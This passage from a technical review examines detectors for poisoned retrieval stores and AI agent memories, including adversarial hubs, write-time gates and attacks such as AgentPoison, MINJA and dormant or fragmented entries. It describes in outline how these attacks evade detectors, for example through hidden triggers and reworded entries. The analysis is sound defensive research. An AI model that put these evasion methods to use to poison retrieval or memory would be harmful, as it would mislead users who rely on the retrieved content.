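Embeddings presumably behave in a similar way. A false document about login systems is close to the average embedding of a computer security collection and much farther from that of an encyclopedia. But an encyclopedia also has many legitimate articles far from its average, which may be why the distance test reached only 0.182 there. This pattern is a problem for defenders because an attacker who wants to mislead security staff would choose a collection of security documents, where the false document is closer to the average.

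The attacks also behaved differently on the two collections. On Wikipedia, the retriever returned both documents of every pair among the top ten results for the target question, but it also returned poison for 50% to 70% of the ordinary test questions. On the security posts, both documents reached the top ten in only four of nine attacks, and in six of the nine the poison was absent from the results for most ordinary questions. Thornton again attributes the difference to vocabulary. Competition from other documents may matter just as much, because an encyclopedia has few articles that could outrank the poison on a security question.

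A follow-up experiment fits this second explanation. Thornton ran 25 more attacks on a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, about 2% of the full collection, and the poison appeared more often for ordinary questions, at average rates between 92% and 100%. A detector that uses sample queries might therefore look better in a small trial than in the full store.

### Comparing sensitive and ordinary queries

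The detector with the best scores looks at when the retriever returns a document, instead of where its embedding lies. For a document d, the score is

QPD(d) = f_s(d) / (f_s(d) + f_o(d)),

where f_s is how often the retriever returns the document for sensitive queries, and f_o is how often it does so for ordinary ones. A document that appears eight times for sensitive queries and twice for ordinary ones scores 0.8. Thornton intended the score for monitoring a system in use, but a defender could also calculate it at write time with sentinel queries of both kinds.

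The score is based on the idea that an attacker wants the poison to appear only for certain questions, which would bring the score close to 1. On Wikipedia the poison also appeared for other questions, so its score was probably well below 1. The method may have worked there simply because the retriever hardly ever returns an ordinary encyclopedia article for a sensitive security question. Among the security posts, a legitimate answer about regaining access to a locked account could also get a high score, which would explain the fall from 0.632 to 0.171.

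The defender also has to decide which queries are sensitive. This may be fairly easy in a security collection, but a false refund policy in a shop's help desk would target a question that nobody would consider sensitive.

### How much poison is behind the scores

*Semantic Chameleon* does not give the number of poisoned documents in the detector test. It reports recall of 16.7%, 66.7% and 100%, which would fit six documents, two for each scenario. An F1 of 0.632 would then mean that the detector found all six and raised seven false alarms. An F1 of 0.014 could mean that it found one of the six and flagged about 136 legitimate posts, or that it found all six and flagged about 845.

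Recall is very uncertain because there are so few poisoned documents. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the query-pattern score found 66.7% of the poisoned documents in the Wikipedia collection and 16.7% of those among the security posts. If these percentages are four of six and one of six, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The false-positive rates are more reliable because they come from tens of thousands of legitimate documents.

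The recall and F1 reported for the rare-word detector on the security posts are also inconsistent. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector reportedly found 66.7% of the poisoned documents, with 68 false alarms. If there were six poisoned documents, that would give an F1 of about 0.10, ten times the best score in the table. More poisoned documents would widen the gap. The recall is probably the mistaken figure, because Thornton also describes this detector as close to random on the security posts, which agrees with the low F1.

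These results differ from the medical ones partly because the studies measure accuracy differently. If Xian and colleagues' detector found all six poisoned documents among the security posts at its intended 5% false-positive rate, it would also flag about 3,400 legitimate posts. Its F1 would then be 0.0035, lower than the 0.014 for distance from the average. A stricter threshold might raise the score considerably, but Thornton did not test Mahalanobis distance, so his results do not show whether the medical detector would fail on security posts.

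### From a false-positive rate to alarms per day

*Semantic Chameleon* also converts false-positive rates into daily alerts. At a rate of 0.01%, it lists 6.8 alerts a day for the security posts and 9.7 for Wikipedia, and concludes that people could review them by hand. These figures are 0.01% of the collection sizes, 67,941 and 96,561, so the calculation assumes that the system checks every stored document once a day. Thornton describes the rate as one false alarm per 10,000 retrievals, but the calculation doesn't use the number of retrievals.

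The workload of a write-time check depends on how many documents arrive. If 500 arrive each day, a false-positive rate of 0.01% means one false alarm every 20 days on average. Even a daily scan might create less work than you would expect from the figures, because it would often flag the same documents again and staff would need to review each only once.

At this threshold, the query-pattern score raised few alarms but missed five-sixths of the poisoned documents among the security posts.

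## Experiments on documents retrieved for too many queries

The best-scoring detector in Thornton's experiments requires someone to decide which queries are sensitive. A simpler test looks for hubs by counting how many queries on any topic retrieve each document. But large collections also contain legitimate hubs, which can cause false alarms.

### Why hubs exist

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, a peer-reviewed study, showed that hubs appear without any attacker. For each point x in a collection, they counted

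N_k(x) = the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours.

The average of N_k is always k, because every point has exactly k nearest neighbours. In low dimensions most points are close to that average. The researchers generated 10,000 random points and set k to 5. When each point consisted of three numbers, no point appeared in many more than a dozen nearest-neighbour lists. With 100 numbers per point, a few points appeared in hundreds of lists, which left fewer places for the rest. Across 50 real datasets, some of them text, hubs also tended to be stronger in data with more dimensions.

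Hubs arise because, as dimensions are added, a point near the centre becomes more likely to be closer to other points than they are to each other. Suppose that each point consists of 100 independent numbers with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A point at the centre would be about 10 units from nearly all the others, while nearly all pairs of the other points would be about 14 units apart. Real data usually form clusters, and hubs tend to lie near the centres of those clusters.

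This is a problem for the outlier tests in the earlier sections, which flag documents far from all the others. Such documents are rarely the nearest neighbour of any other point, so the retriever seldom returns them. A hub near the average would get an unusually low outlier score.

A defender could reverse the test and flag documents that are too close to the centre of a cluster, where few legitimate ones lie. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried such a filter on a question-answering collection in the preprint *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*. It flagged 98.3% of hubs built from the stored embeddings, but only 13.5% of hubs built from queries in other datasets. The embeddings of questions and documents occupy somewhat different regions, so a hub can be central to the questions but not to the documents. Counting how often queries retrieve an entry is a more direct test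 for hubs.

### Hubs made on purpose

In the preprint *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), a different team from the Zhang and colleagues cited earlier, tested how strong a deliberate hub could be. They searched a store of 5,000 photographs using 25,000 captions as queries. One slightly altered image, made using only 100 captions, became the top result for 21,136 captions. The strongest natural hub was the top result for 102.

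That result may not apply to a store of text. The encoder in this experiment places images and captions in different regions of the embedding space, so even a caption and its correct photograph had an average cosine similarity of only 0.31. The altered image averaged 0.39 across all captions, enough to outrank many correct photographs. When both the queries and the stored items were images, a hub was the top result for only 4% to 20% of queries, depending on the encoder. It reached the top ten for 67% to 91%, but that store held only 200 images. Searching text documents with text queries is probably closer to searching images with images.

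The researchers also made hubs aimed at captions on one subject. These are harder to defend against because fewer sample queries retrieve them. One defence keeps a bank of typical queries and lowers the ranking of items that those queries retrieve too often. It reduced the share of captions for which a general hub was the top result from 85% to zero, but for single-subject hubs the share fell only from 100% to 95%.

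### Cisco's scanner

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from a team based mainly at the technology company Cisco, describes an open-source tool that looks for hubs in a vector database. The tool first assembles a set of sample queries. The benchmark tests used 10,000 queries, half of them embeddings of randomly chosen stored items and half cluster centres. The tool can also use real user queries if the defender has them.

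It then retrieves the 20 nearest items for each sample query and counts how often each item appears, giving more weight to appearances near the top of the list or with high similarity.

The next step converts each item's count into a z-score, which measures how far it is from a typical count. An ordinary z-score uses the mean and standard deviation, but a strong hub raises both and so makes itself look less unusual. The tool uses the median instead, together with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance from the median. A common form of this robust z-score is

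z = (h − median) / (1.4826 × MAD),

where h is the item's count or retrieval rate, and the factor 1.4826 makes the result comparable with an ordinary z-score for normally distributed data. Suppose that five items appear 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 times. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation about 15, so the last item has an ordinary z-score of only 2. The median is 3 and the MAD is 1, which gives it a robust z-score of 25.

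The formula needs an adjustment in large stores. In a store of a million items, 10,000 queries that return 20 items each can retrieve at most 200,000 different items. Most counts are then zero, so the median and the MAD are also zero, and the formula divides by zero. A defender can set a minimum for the divisor or use many more queries.

The tool also measures how widely an item's appearances spread across subjects. It groups the sample queries into clusters and calculates

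spread = −Σ p_c log p_c / log C,

where C is the number of clusters and p_c is the share of the item's appearances that come from cluster c. The result is 0 if all appearances come from one cluster and 1 if they come equally from all of them. With four clusters, an item that appears equally often in two and never in the others scores 0.5. In the tests, general hubs scored 0.92 and hubs aimed at one subject scored 0.06, so this measure helps only with the general ones.

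A final test adds small random changes to the queries and counts retrievals again. A hub should stay in the results when the queries move slightly, while an ordinary item should drop out. To save time, the tool tests only the 200 most suspicious items by default. The published results are hard to interpret because Habler and colleagues say the test helps to catch a simpler type of hub, made by averaging document embeddings, yet these hubs changed by up to 68% when the queries moved. Stable items are meant to score higher, so the test should make such hubs look less suspicious.

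The tool adds up the scores, weighting the z-score by 1, spread by 0.3 and stability by 0.2. Other scores cover single subjects and searches between text and images.

### What the scanner found

Habler and colleagues planted hubs in three collections of about 5,000 items each. They ranked all items by score and assumed that staff would review a fixed share from the top.

| Collection | Planted hubs | Share flagged | Items flagged | Recall | Precision |
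|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 (images) | 10 | 0.2% | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| Food-101 (images) | 10 | 0.4% | 20 | 100% | 50% |
| MS-COCO (images) | 10 | 0.2% | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| MS-COCO (images) | 10 | 0.4% | 20 | 100% | 50% |
| FiQA (financial text) | 5 | 0.1% | 5 | 100% | 100% |

In both image collections, the tool ranked nine of the ten hubs among the first ten items and all ten among the first 20. The text result is perfect but is based on only five hubs. Missing one hub lowers recall by 10 percentage points in the image experiments and 20 in the text experiment, so these experiments cannot distinguish a very good detector from a perfect one.

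The precision figures also depend on how many items the researchers chose to review. They flagged as many items as there were hubs, or twice as many, but a defender wouldn't know how many hubs there were. In a clean store, reviewing 0.2% of the items would produce only false alarms. A fixed score threshold would avoid this, and Habler and colleagues propose one based on a separate test with a million web passages.

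When 0.2% of items were flagged, retrieval counting alone found eight of the ten Food-101 hubs. Counting combined with the spread measure found all ten, and the full tool found nine. This supports combining counting with spread, but gives no evidence that the tool's other scores improved detection on Food-101.

The z-score also becomes less reliable as more of the collection is poisoned, because hubs then compete with one another and shift what counts as typical. When up to 2% of a collection was poisoned, AUROC was 1.00 in all five collections tested. At 10%, it was still 1.00 for MS-COCO but fell to 0.76 for a collection of computer code. Few attackers could supply a tenth of a large company's documents, though this might be possible in a small store. The hubs in these tests were not designed to avoid the detector.

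The tool scans entries after a system has stored them, so users can still receive a poisoned document before the next scan. In a Cisco blog post, Chang, Habler and Narajala present it as a way to audit vector databases and say that the research supports one of the company's security products. The researchers list checking documents during indexing as future work.

### Which queries to use as samples

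A hub is visible only if the sample queries resemble the ones it targets. Li and colleagues tested this with a simpler counting filter. They used a small sample of the stored documents as queries and removed any entry that these retrieved more than twice as often as the median retrieved entry. They then measured what share of users' top-ten results was poisoned:

| Collection | Hubs based on stored documents: before → after | Hubs based on outside queries: before → after |
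|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0% → 7.1% | 93.4% → 91.9% |
| MS MARCO | 54.9% → 1.5% | 39.0% → 17.4% |
| Natural Questions | 52.9% → 1.6% | 81.5% → 68.1% |

The filter removed most of the first group's influence but did little against the second on HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The second group's hubs were near the questions, so the sample, which consisted of documents, rarely retrieved them. Li and colleagues assumed a powerful attacker who inserts embeddings directly and contributes about 1% of the store, but the same sampling problem should arise with weaker attackers.

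Cisco's benchmark scans also used only stored items and cluster centres as sample queries, and they still detected hubs optimized for separate target queries. Document samples are therefore sometimes adequate, but a defender can't easily tell in advance when they will be, so it is safer to include real questions, or at least text written as questions.

### Counting retrievals before saving a document

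Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, a preprint, moved the count to write time. Their gate uses sentinel queries to score a new document before it enters the store. For each sentinel q_j, the system records a threshold τ_j, the similarity of the tenth-best document already in the store. A new document d would enter that sentinel's top ten if its similarity were higher than τ_j. Its score is the share of sentinels for which this happens:

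h(d) = (1/M) Σ_j 1[d · q_j > τ_j].

Here M is the number of sentinels, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. All embeddings have length 1, so the dot product d · q_j is the cosine similarity. The gate saves the document if h(d) is no higher than a limit θ and otherwise holds it for review.

Suppose a shop keeps five sentinels, with thresholds of 0.70, 0.72, 0.68, 0.75 and 0.71. A new entry has similarities of 0.74, 0.60, 0.55, 0.61 and 0.58. It exceeds only the first threshold, so its score is 0.2. An entry with a similarity of 0.73 to every sentinel exceeds four of the five thresholds and scores 0.8, although it is less similar to the first sentinel than the first entry is.

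The main experiment used 100,000 documents, of which 57% were about finance and most of the rest about COVID-19 and other biomedical research. The 5,571 sentinels were half of the available test queries plus the centres of 500 topic clusters. The simulated attacker used the other half of the queries. This prevented exact overlap, but the sentinels came from the same datasets and covered the same topics as the attacker's queries. A defender with a new store would have no such sample of queries and might do worse.

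Pathak and Sharma calibrated the limit to a 1% false-positive rate on 5,000 separate documents, which gave θ = 0.0007. With 5,571 sentinels, the gate holds back a document that would enter the top ten for more than about four of them (0.0007 × 5,571 = 3.9). This is less strict than it may seem, because the sentinels have only 55,710 top-ten places for 100,000 documents, an average of about half a place per document.

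### Recall and false alarms at the gate

The gate caught all 24 general hubs in the main experiment. It also caught all the hubs aimed at one topic when they used a trade-off between reach and visibility that the researchers had chosen in advance. Hubs with less reach were harder to detect:

| Share of the target topic's queries reached | Average share of sentinels reached | Recall |
|---|---|---|
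| 93% | 21.1% | 100% |
| 59% | 6.6% | 100% |
| 25% | 1.1% | 92.5% |
| 7% | below 0.1% | 35.5% |

This is useful because an attacker must give up most of the attack's reach to pass the gate. However, whether reaching 7% of a topic's queries is harmless depends on the topic.

These hubs were embeddings with no text behind them, but an attacker who submits documents must find text that the encoder maps to a suitable embedding. When Pathak and Sharma made hubs from actual text, the gate's recall averaged 0.91 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.07 and a low of 0.79. The text was a string of valid words that made no sense together, so a reviewer or a text filter would probably notice it. Recall also depends on the encoder. With E5-large, the gate caught only 58% of topic hubs, even in the embedding-only test.

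False alarms were concentrated among natural hubs, the 1,000 documents that the test queries retrieved most often. The gate held back 86% of these, but only 1.1% of overview and definition passages, 1.2% of random documents and none of 1,500 Wikipedia passages. In a second collection of 100,000 general web and encyclopedia documents, it held back 94% of natural hubs.

The overall false-positive rate remains near 1% because natural hubs are only 1% of the collection. A rate of 1.2% across the whole collection would give about 1,200 false alarms, so the 862 natural hubs flagged must account for most of them. These errors do more harm than false alarms on other documents because hubs answer the most queries, and a company would notice if its most useful manuals were held back for a week.

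Pathak and Sharma conclude that the count can't separate natural hubs from malicious ones and recommend checking a document's source as well. Their scores suggest that the count could separate them better than this implies. The median natural hub reached about six sentinels, and 99% of natural hubs reached no more than about 16. A malicious hub that reached 59% of its topic's queries reached about 370 sentinels on average. A limit of 16 would let nearly all natural hubs through and probably stop the stronger attacks. But it would lower recall on malicious hubs that reach fewer sentinels, and perhaps on those made of real text, for which the researchers report no such averages.

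The gate does not cover poison aimed at a single question. A false refund policy that ranks first for one sentinel and no others scores 1/5,571, far below the limit. The attack by Zou and colleagues described in the first section is also aimed at single questions. A coordinated group of documents can pass too, because each one needs to reach only a few queries.

### The cost of checking every document

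Each new document can change the thresholds, so the system has to update them. For every sentinel, it keeps a list of the 50 highest similarities and inserts the new document's similarity if it is high enough. The time this takes doesn't grow with the number of stored documents, and the thresholds exactly matched a full recalculation in stores of up to 80,000 documents.

On a laptop, the gate took 0.18 milliseconds to score a document and 0.72 to update the thresholds, together 3.1% of the 29.3 milliseconds needed to add a document. That share is small mainly because the encoder took 26.4 milliseconds, and it would be larger with a faster encoder. When the researchers left out encoding and added documents in eight parallel threads, the gate reduced the rate by 29%, from 4,951 to 3,523 documents per second, which is still far more than most stores need.

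Large databases search approximately to save time, which can make the thresholds slightly wrong. In a test with a common approximate index, 1.2% of the gate's decisions changed, mostly for natural hubs. None of these changes let an attack through.

### Whether to count by topic

A hub aimed at one subject might stand out among queries on that subject but barely show up in a count over all queries. The two teams reached different conclusions about whether counting separately for each topic helps.

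Habler and colleagues placed ten topic hubs in a store that also held 15 harmless general hubs. When they counted retrievals over all queries and flagged the top ten items, recall was 0%, because harmless hubs filled all ten places. When they used only queries from the targeted topic, recall was 100%. The count over all queries still ranked the topic hubs near the top. Its AUROC was 0.995, which in a store of about 5,000 items means that a topic hub ranked below roughly 25 legitimate items on average. Reviewing 50 items would probably have caught most of the ten. To use the topic-specific count, a defender would have to know which topic was targeted or check every topic, and reviewing ten items in each of 100 topics would mean 1,000 reviews.

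Pathak and Sharma compared their overall count with a score that takes the most unusual result from any topic:

z(d) = max_t (s_t(d) − med_t) / max(1.4826 × MAD_t, 1/n_t).

s_t(d) is the share of topic t's sentinels whose top ten the document would enter, n_t is the number of those sentinels, and med_t and MAD_t describe typical documents. The minimum of 1/n_t prevents division by zero. The topic score did not achieve higher recall than the overall count with any of the five encoders. With four of them, the overall count already had a recall of 1.0, so no improvement was possible. The result for E5-large is more informative, because the overall count missed 42% of the topic hubs and the topic score found no more.

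Repeated runs gave slightly less clear results. The topic score gave no improvement in three of the five runs, and raised recall by 0.025 and 0.065 in the other two. Its average recall on hubs made of real text was 0.85, lower than the overall count's 0.91. With the smallest encoder, MiniLM, it also held back 33% of the overview passages.

The researchers explain this by the shape of the embedding space. Many encoders place all their embeddings in a narrow cone instead of spreading them evenly in every direction, a property called anisotropy. Pathak and Sharma measured the cosine similarity between the average query on each topic and the average of all queries. It ranged from 0.47 for MiniLM to 0.96 for E5-large, or angles of about 62° and 16°. In a narrow cone, moving a document's embedding towards one topic's queries also moves it towards queries on other topics, so the document can't be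 prominent in one topic and invisible overall. The researchers searched directly for an embedding that met both conditions and found none.

Their results only partly support this explanation. If it were the main reason, the topic score should have helped most with MiniLM, where the topics are furthest apart, but it did not help there either. The overall count should also have worked best with E5-large, but it worked worst there. A direction shared by all embeddings also brings legitimate documents closer to the queries, which raises the thresholds a hub has to beat.

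The way the topic score is calculated may explain more. A typical document reaches none of a topic's sentinels, so med_t and MAD_t are both 0 and the formula reduces to the number of the topic's sentinels that the document reaches. With the limit at about four sentinels, the overall count already flags any document that reaches five in one topic, because that document has reached at least five overall. The topic score can therefore find hardly anything new. A higher limit, chosen to let natural hubs through, might make the topic score more useful.

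Pathak and Sharma found an exception in the COVID-19 documents, which cover a narrow subject and had only 50 test queries. A hub could be retrieved for a substantial share of the topic's queries and still pass both checks. If half of those queries were sentinels, a hub retrieved for 16% of them would have a count of only four. The topic score did worse than the overall count here because legitimate documents on a narrow subject are often retrieved for the same queries, so a high count within the topic is normal. More sentinels on the subject would at least make the overall count more sensitive to such a hub.

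The two teams' results are compatible because Cisco's test limited how many items staff could review, while the gate had no such limit. Pathak and Sharma also ran Cisco's detector on their own collection, where it found every hub with or without the division into topics. Counting by topic therefore seems more useful for deciding which flagged documents to review first than for deciding which to store.

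## Experiments on the memories of AI agents

Pathak and Sharma's gate relied on thousands of legitimate documents and sample queries. An AI agent that keeps notes about one user may never have that much data. The detector in *MEMSAD*, a preprint by Ishrith Gowda, needs only a list of recent queries and about 50 legitimate entries. It flags entries that are suspiciously close to the recent queries, rather than outliers.

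### How agent memory differs from a document store

Gowda puts the active memory of one user at 100 to 1,000 entries, covering whatever the user has mentioned, such as appointments, preferences, settings and past conversations. Most document stores have a subject, so a defender can check whether a new document fits it, but in a personal memory an entry on a new subject is normal.

The agent adds to this memory all the time and often writes the entries itself. In Bhowmik's experiments with Mem0, a memory system in which a language model extracts notes from conversations, 150 turns produced between 162 and 280 notes. Two stores built from the same conversation on different days matched on at most 47 of the 150 turns, partly because Mem0 puts the current date in its instructions to the model. A detector that checks finished notes therefore receives an attacker's text only after the agent has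 paraphrased it.

New entries can also contradict old ones for good reasons. When a user moves house, the new address should replace the old one, and an attack that changes an address looks much the same. A company might have staff who review flagged documents, but nobody is likely to review a personal assistant's notes, so if the detector rejects a legitimate note, the agent won't remember it.

A poisoned entry has many chances to do harm because it stays in memory. Gowda considers an attack whose poisoned entry is retrieved for only 14% of the questions it targets. If a user asks five such questions per session, each with the same independent chance of retrieving the entry, there is a more than 90% chance that the agent will retrieve it at least once within four sessions.

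### Scoring an entry by its closeness to recent queries

Poison has to be close to a question to be retrieved for it, so closeness itself can serve as a warning sign. Gowda's detector keeps a list of recent queries and drops the oldest as new ones arrive. For a new entry c and recent queries q₁ to q_m, the score is

s(c) = ½ max_i cos(c, q_i) + ½ · (1/m) Σ_i cos(c, q_i).

The first half is the entry's similarity to the nearest query, which is high for poison aimed at a single question. The second half is its average similarity to all the queries, which is high for an entry that is moderately close to many of them. The detector also scores a set of legitimate entries and calculates their mean score μ and standard deviation σ. It rejects a new entry if

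s(c) > μ + 2σ.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the list holds four queries and legitimate entries have a mean score of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The threshold is then 0.40.

| New entry (invented) | Similarity to the four queries | Maximum | Mean | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary note | 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Save |
| Poison aimed at one question | 0.80, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 | Reject |
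| Poison aimed at all four | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Reject |
| Answer to a recent question | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Reject |

Unlike Pathak and Sharma's gate, this detector can find poison aimed at one question, provided that the user has recently asked something similar.

The last row shows a false alarm. A user asks when the dentist is free, and the agent then notes the date of the appointment. The note's embedding is close to the question's because the note answers the question. Such notes are probably common in real conversations, but an experiment would include hardly any if its legitimate entries did not come from the same conversations as its queries.

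### Recall on three attacks

Gowda tested the detector on a memory of 1,000 synthetic entries in seven categories, including calendar events, preferences and configuration settings. The encoder was MiniLM, and 50 legitimate entries set the threshold. The three attacks differ in how much access the attacker needs:

| Attack | Attacker's access | Poisoned entries | Target queries that retrieve poison | Recall | AUROC |
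|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | Can write to the memory and add a trigger to queries | 5 | 100% | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| MINJA | Can only send queries to the agent | 10 | 14% | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| InjecMEM | Has a single interaction | 15 | 7% | 0.20 | 0.82 |

The detector flagged no legitimate entries, but it also missed every entry from AgentPoison, the only attack that worked reliably. Its AUROC against AgentPoison was still 0.87, because the attack's entries scored higher than most legitimate ones while staying below the threshold. The read-time detector that Kumar and Sahaym tested had much the same problem.

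The trigger explains most of the failure. An AgentPoison entry has a cosine similarity of about 0.45 to a target query without the trigger, which is below the threshold of about 0.48. Adding the trigger to the query raises the similarity to about 0.78. When Gowda included the trigger in the calibration queries, recall rose from 0.00 to 1.00 without false positives. But a defender doesn't normally know the trigger. Queries containing it would appear in the list only after the attacker started using it, and by then the poison would usually be in memory.

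The other recall figures are imprecise because there were so few poisoned entries. If 0.40 means four entries out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. For MINJA, Gowda also reports recall of 0.80 and 1.00 in other tests with 1,000 entries and the same threshold rule. Gowda attributes such variation to the number of poisoned entries and the calibration. Recall on InjecMEM ranged from 0.00 to 1.00 across six encoders, so a defender would have to test the detector on their own encoder before relying on it.

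The experiment better supports the idea of comparing entries with queries. Gowda ran three other detectors on the same memory, with the trigger in the calibration queries for AgentPoison. An energy score, which also uses similarity to queries, had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.97 and did better than Gowda's own detector on MINJA. The two detectors that measure distance from clean entries had AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.79. One of these was the Mahalanobis detector that flagged nearly every legitimate entry.

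Gowda attributes that result to the diversity of the memory, but the amount of data may matter just as much. MiniLM embeddings have 384 dimensions, so if the Mahalanobis detector also used only 50 clean entries, it would have had the zero-variance problem described earlier in at least 335 directions. Xian and colleagues' success with the same method on medical collections is therefore hard to repeat on a small memory, whatever it contains.

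A detector that misses even a few entries may not slow an attack. Gowda simulated 20 agents sharing one memory, which started with five poisoned entries, and gave the detector the trigger. The poison still reached every agent as fast as it did without a defence. A stricter threshold of μ + σ stopped the spread, but in a separate test with 200 entries it rejected 10% of the legitimate ones.

### False alarms and changing queries

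If scores followed a normal distribution, a threshold two standard deviations above the mean would flag about 2.3% of legitimate entries. The main experiment flagged none of 1,000 in any of 20 trials, which may be because the synthetic entries are unusually alike. In another test in the same preprint, Gowda varied the queries used for calibration and found many more false alarms:

| Queries used to set the threshold | False-positive rate |
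|---|---|
| Same subjects as the real queries | 9.0% to 13.8% |
| Half on the same subjects | 37.0% |
| Random | 95.4% |
| Other subjects | 97.4% |

The first row is hard to reconcile with the main experiment's zero, because both used the same number of entries and the same threshold rule. Their AUROCs also match, so a different encoder is unlikely to explain the difference. At a rate of 9% to 14%, an agent that saves 20 notes a day would lose two or three of them.

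The other rows follow from how the detector sets its threshold. Legitimate entries are not very similar to random queries, so they score low and the threshold is set low. The user's real queries are about the same subjects as the entries, so nearly every entry scores above the threshold. A similar problem could arise when a user starts a new job or plans a trip, because the recent queries would no longer resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Recalculating the threshold regularly should help, although it would require legitimate entries on the new subjects.

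### Where the perfect score comes from

The abstract of *MEMSAD* reports a recall of 1.00 with no false positives on all three attacks. That result comes from a combination of defences. The main text describes the combination as a weighted vote between a watermark, a set of text rules and a comparison with 16 fixed sample queries, and does not include the new detector. According to an appendix, the reported combination instead rejects an entry if the watermark, the query comparison or the new detector flags it.

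The watermark is a statistical pattern that the system leaves in the wording of each legitimate entry, so that it can reject entries without the pattern. In the simulation, the watermark alone had a recall of 1.00 and no false positives, so the combination's score gives no evidence about the detector. A watermark also requires control over everything that enters the memory. If an agent stores what an attacker told it, the system may mark the poison as legitimate.

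Gowda acknowledges that MINJA gets around the watermark in this way, and credits the new detector for the perfect recall on that attack. The published figures don't support this, since the detector found 40% of the MINJA entries and the sample queries found 7%, so together they could have found at most 47%.

An attacker who knows about the detector can do better still by rewording the poisoned entries. Between 80% and 100% of the reworded entries evaded the detector, and the agent retrieved them as often as before, even though Gowda proves a link between an entry's detection score and its retrieval rank.

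Gowda had GPT-4o-mini read 20 poisoned and 50 legitimate entries for each attack, and it classified all of them correctly. The poisoned entries contained obvious commands, so this was an easy test for any method that reads text. GPT-4o-mini took about 1.2 seconds per entry, roughly a thousand times as long as the embedding check.

### Direct, fragmented and dormant poison

Poison without obvious commands is harder to recognise. *MemPoison*, a preprint by Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), tested ten language models on 1,227 hand-reviewed cases and measured how often the agent's response matched what the attacker wanted. Each case has background notes, one or more poisoned additions, and a later task for which the agent may retrieve them.

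The cases have three levels of difficulty. In 353 of them, a single entry states something false. In 253, the attacker spreads the false message over several entries that each look harmless. In the remaining 621, the entry is dormant, affecting the agent only in a particular situation, such as when it prepares a monthly report.

Without a defence, 62.6% of responses matched the attacker's aim. GPT-5 had the highest rate of the ten models, at 66.9%, so a stronger model was no protection. The rates with three write-time defences were as follows:

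| Defence | All cases | Single false entry | Fragments | Dormant entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Novelty filter | 43.4% | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| Consistency check | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language-model judge | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |

All these rates are probably a little high. A program labeled the responses by comparing words, and in a sample of 800, it labeled as corrupted 63 responses that human annotators considered ambiguous. In a separate test in which the system rejected every new entry, 3.7% of responses still matched the attacker's aim.

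### What the novelty filter measures

The novelty filter sounds like an outlier detector for embeddings, but it works by counting words. Gao and colleagues define its score as

r = 0.55n + 0.25q + 0.20e,

and the filter rejects an entry when r is above 0.68. Here n is the share of the entry's words that do not occur in trusted memory. The term q measures whether it contains new web domains, email addresses or similar identifiers, and e whether it contains suspicious references to outside systems.

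Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an entry has ten words, four of them new, and one new email address. With q = 1 and e = 0, it scores 0.55 × 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.47, so the filter accepts it. If nine of the ten words were new, it would score 0.745, and the filter would reject it. A user's first note about a new hobby, with a link to a club, could easily score as high. An entry with no new identifiers or outside references scores at most 0.55, so the filter accepts it even if every word is new.

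This explains why the filter did so little against single false entries. An entry that changes a known fact mostly repeats words already in memory. The consistency check, which is designed for this case, looks for entries that share words with a trusted note but give a different address or identifier, or that contain words such as "replace". It reduced the rate for single false entries from 45.4% to 4.8%.

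Fragments can pass either check because each is plausible alone and the check must judge it before the others arrive. A dormant entry may not contradict anything in memory, and the situation in which it does harm has not yet occurred. Gao and colleagues conclude that write-time checks have a structural blind spot for both fragments and dormant entries.

Their results only partly fit that conclusion. The novelty filter reduced the rate for fragments by 61%, compared with 9% for single false entries. An attack in fragments works only if the system stores every piece and the agent retrieves them together. If a filter accepted each of three fragments with a probability of 70%, independently of the others, all three would get through 34% of the time. In 39% of cases, averaged over the write-time defences, the system stored all the fragments but failed to retrieve them together. When it did retrieve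 them all, they influenced the response in 84% of cases.

The language-model judge reduced the rate by 75% for dormant entries and 73% for single false entries. Dormant entries remained a serious problem under most defences partly because they were so effective to begin with. A check based on an instruction's meaning can apparently flag it before the situation that triggers it arises.

None of these three defences uses embeddings, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well an embedding detector would perform. The AgentPoison result suggests that such a detector would be poor at detecting dormant entries. An entry meant for monthly reports would be close to questions about monthly reports, and Gowda's detector could detect it only if the user had recently asked such questions.

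Agents completed 93.7% to 94.0% of the benchmark's clean tasks correctly with these defences, compared with 94.4% without. But these results don't measure how often the novelty filter and the consistency check reject legitimate updates, because both accepted all the background notes without examining them. The calibration procedure aimed to keep 85% of clean entries, which would mean rejecting about 15%. When Gao and colleagues made tasks depend on a legitimate update and rejected every new entry, accuracy was 2.2%. They don't report how the two filters performed on those tasks.

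### Memory systems that rewrite entries

Some memory systems offer protection without a detector. Gowda repeated the three attacks on Mem0, whose language model rewrites each entry before storing it, and counted how often target queries retrieved the poison:

| Attack | Entries stored unchanged | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 100% | 0% |
| MINJA | 14% | 0% |
| InjecMEM | 7% | 5% |

AgentPoison depends on exact wording, which Mem0's rewriting destroys. Mem0 therefore stopped this attack, which the detector had missed completely, but added about three seconds per entry. The small change for InjecMEM could be due to chance, since there were only 100 target queries.

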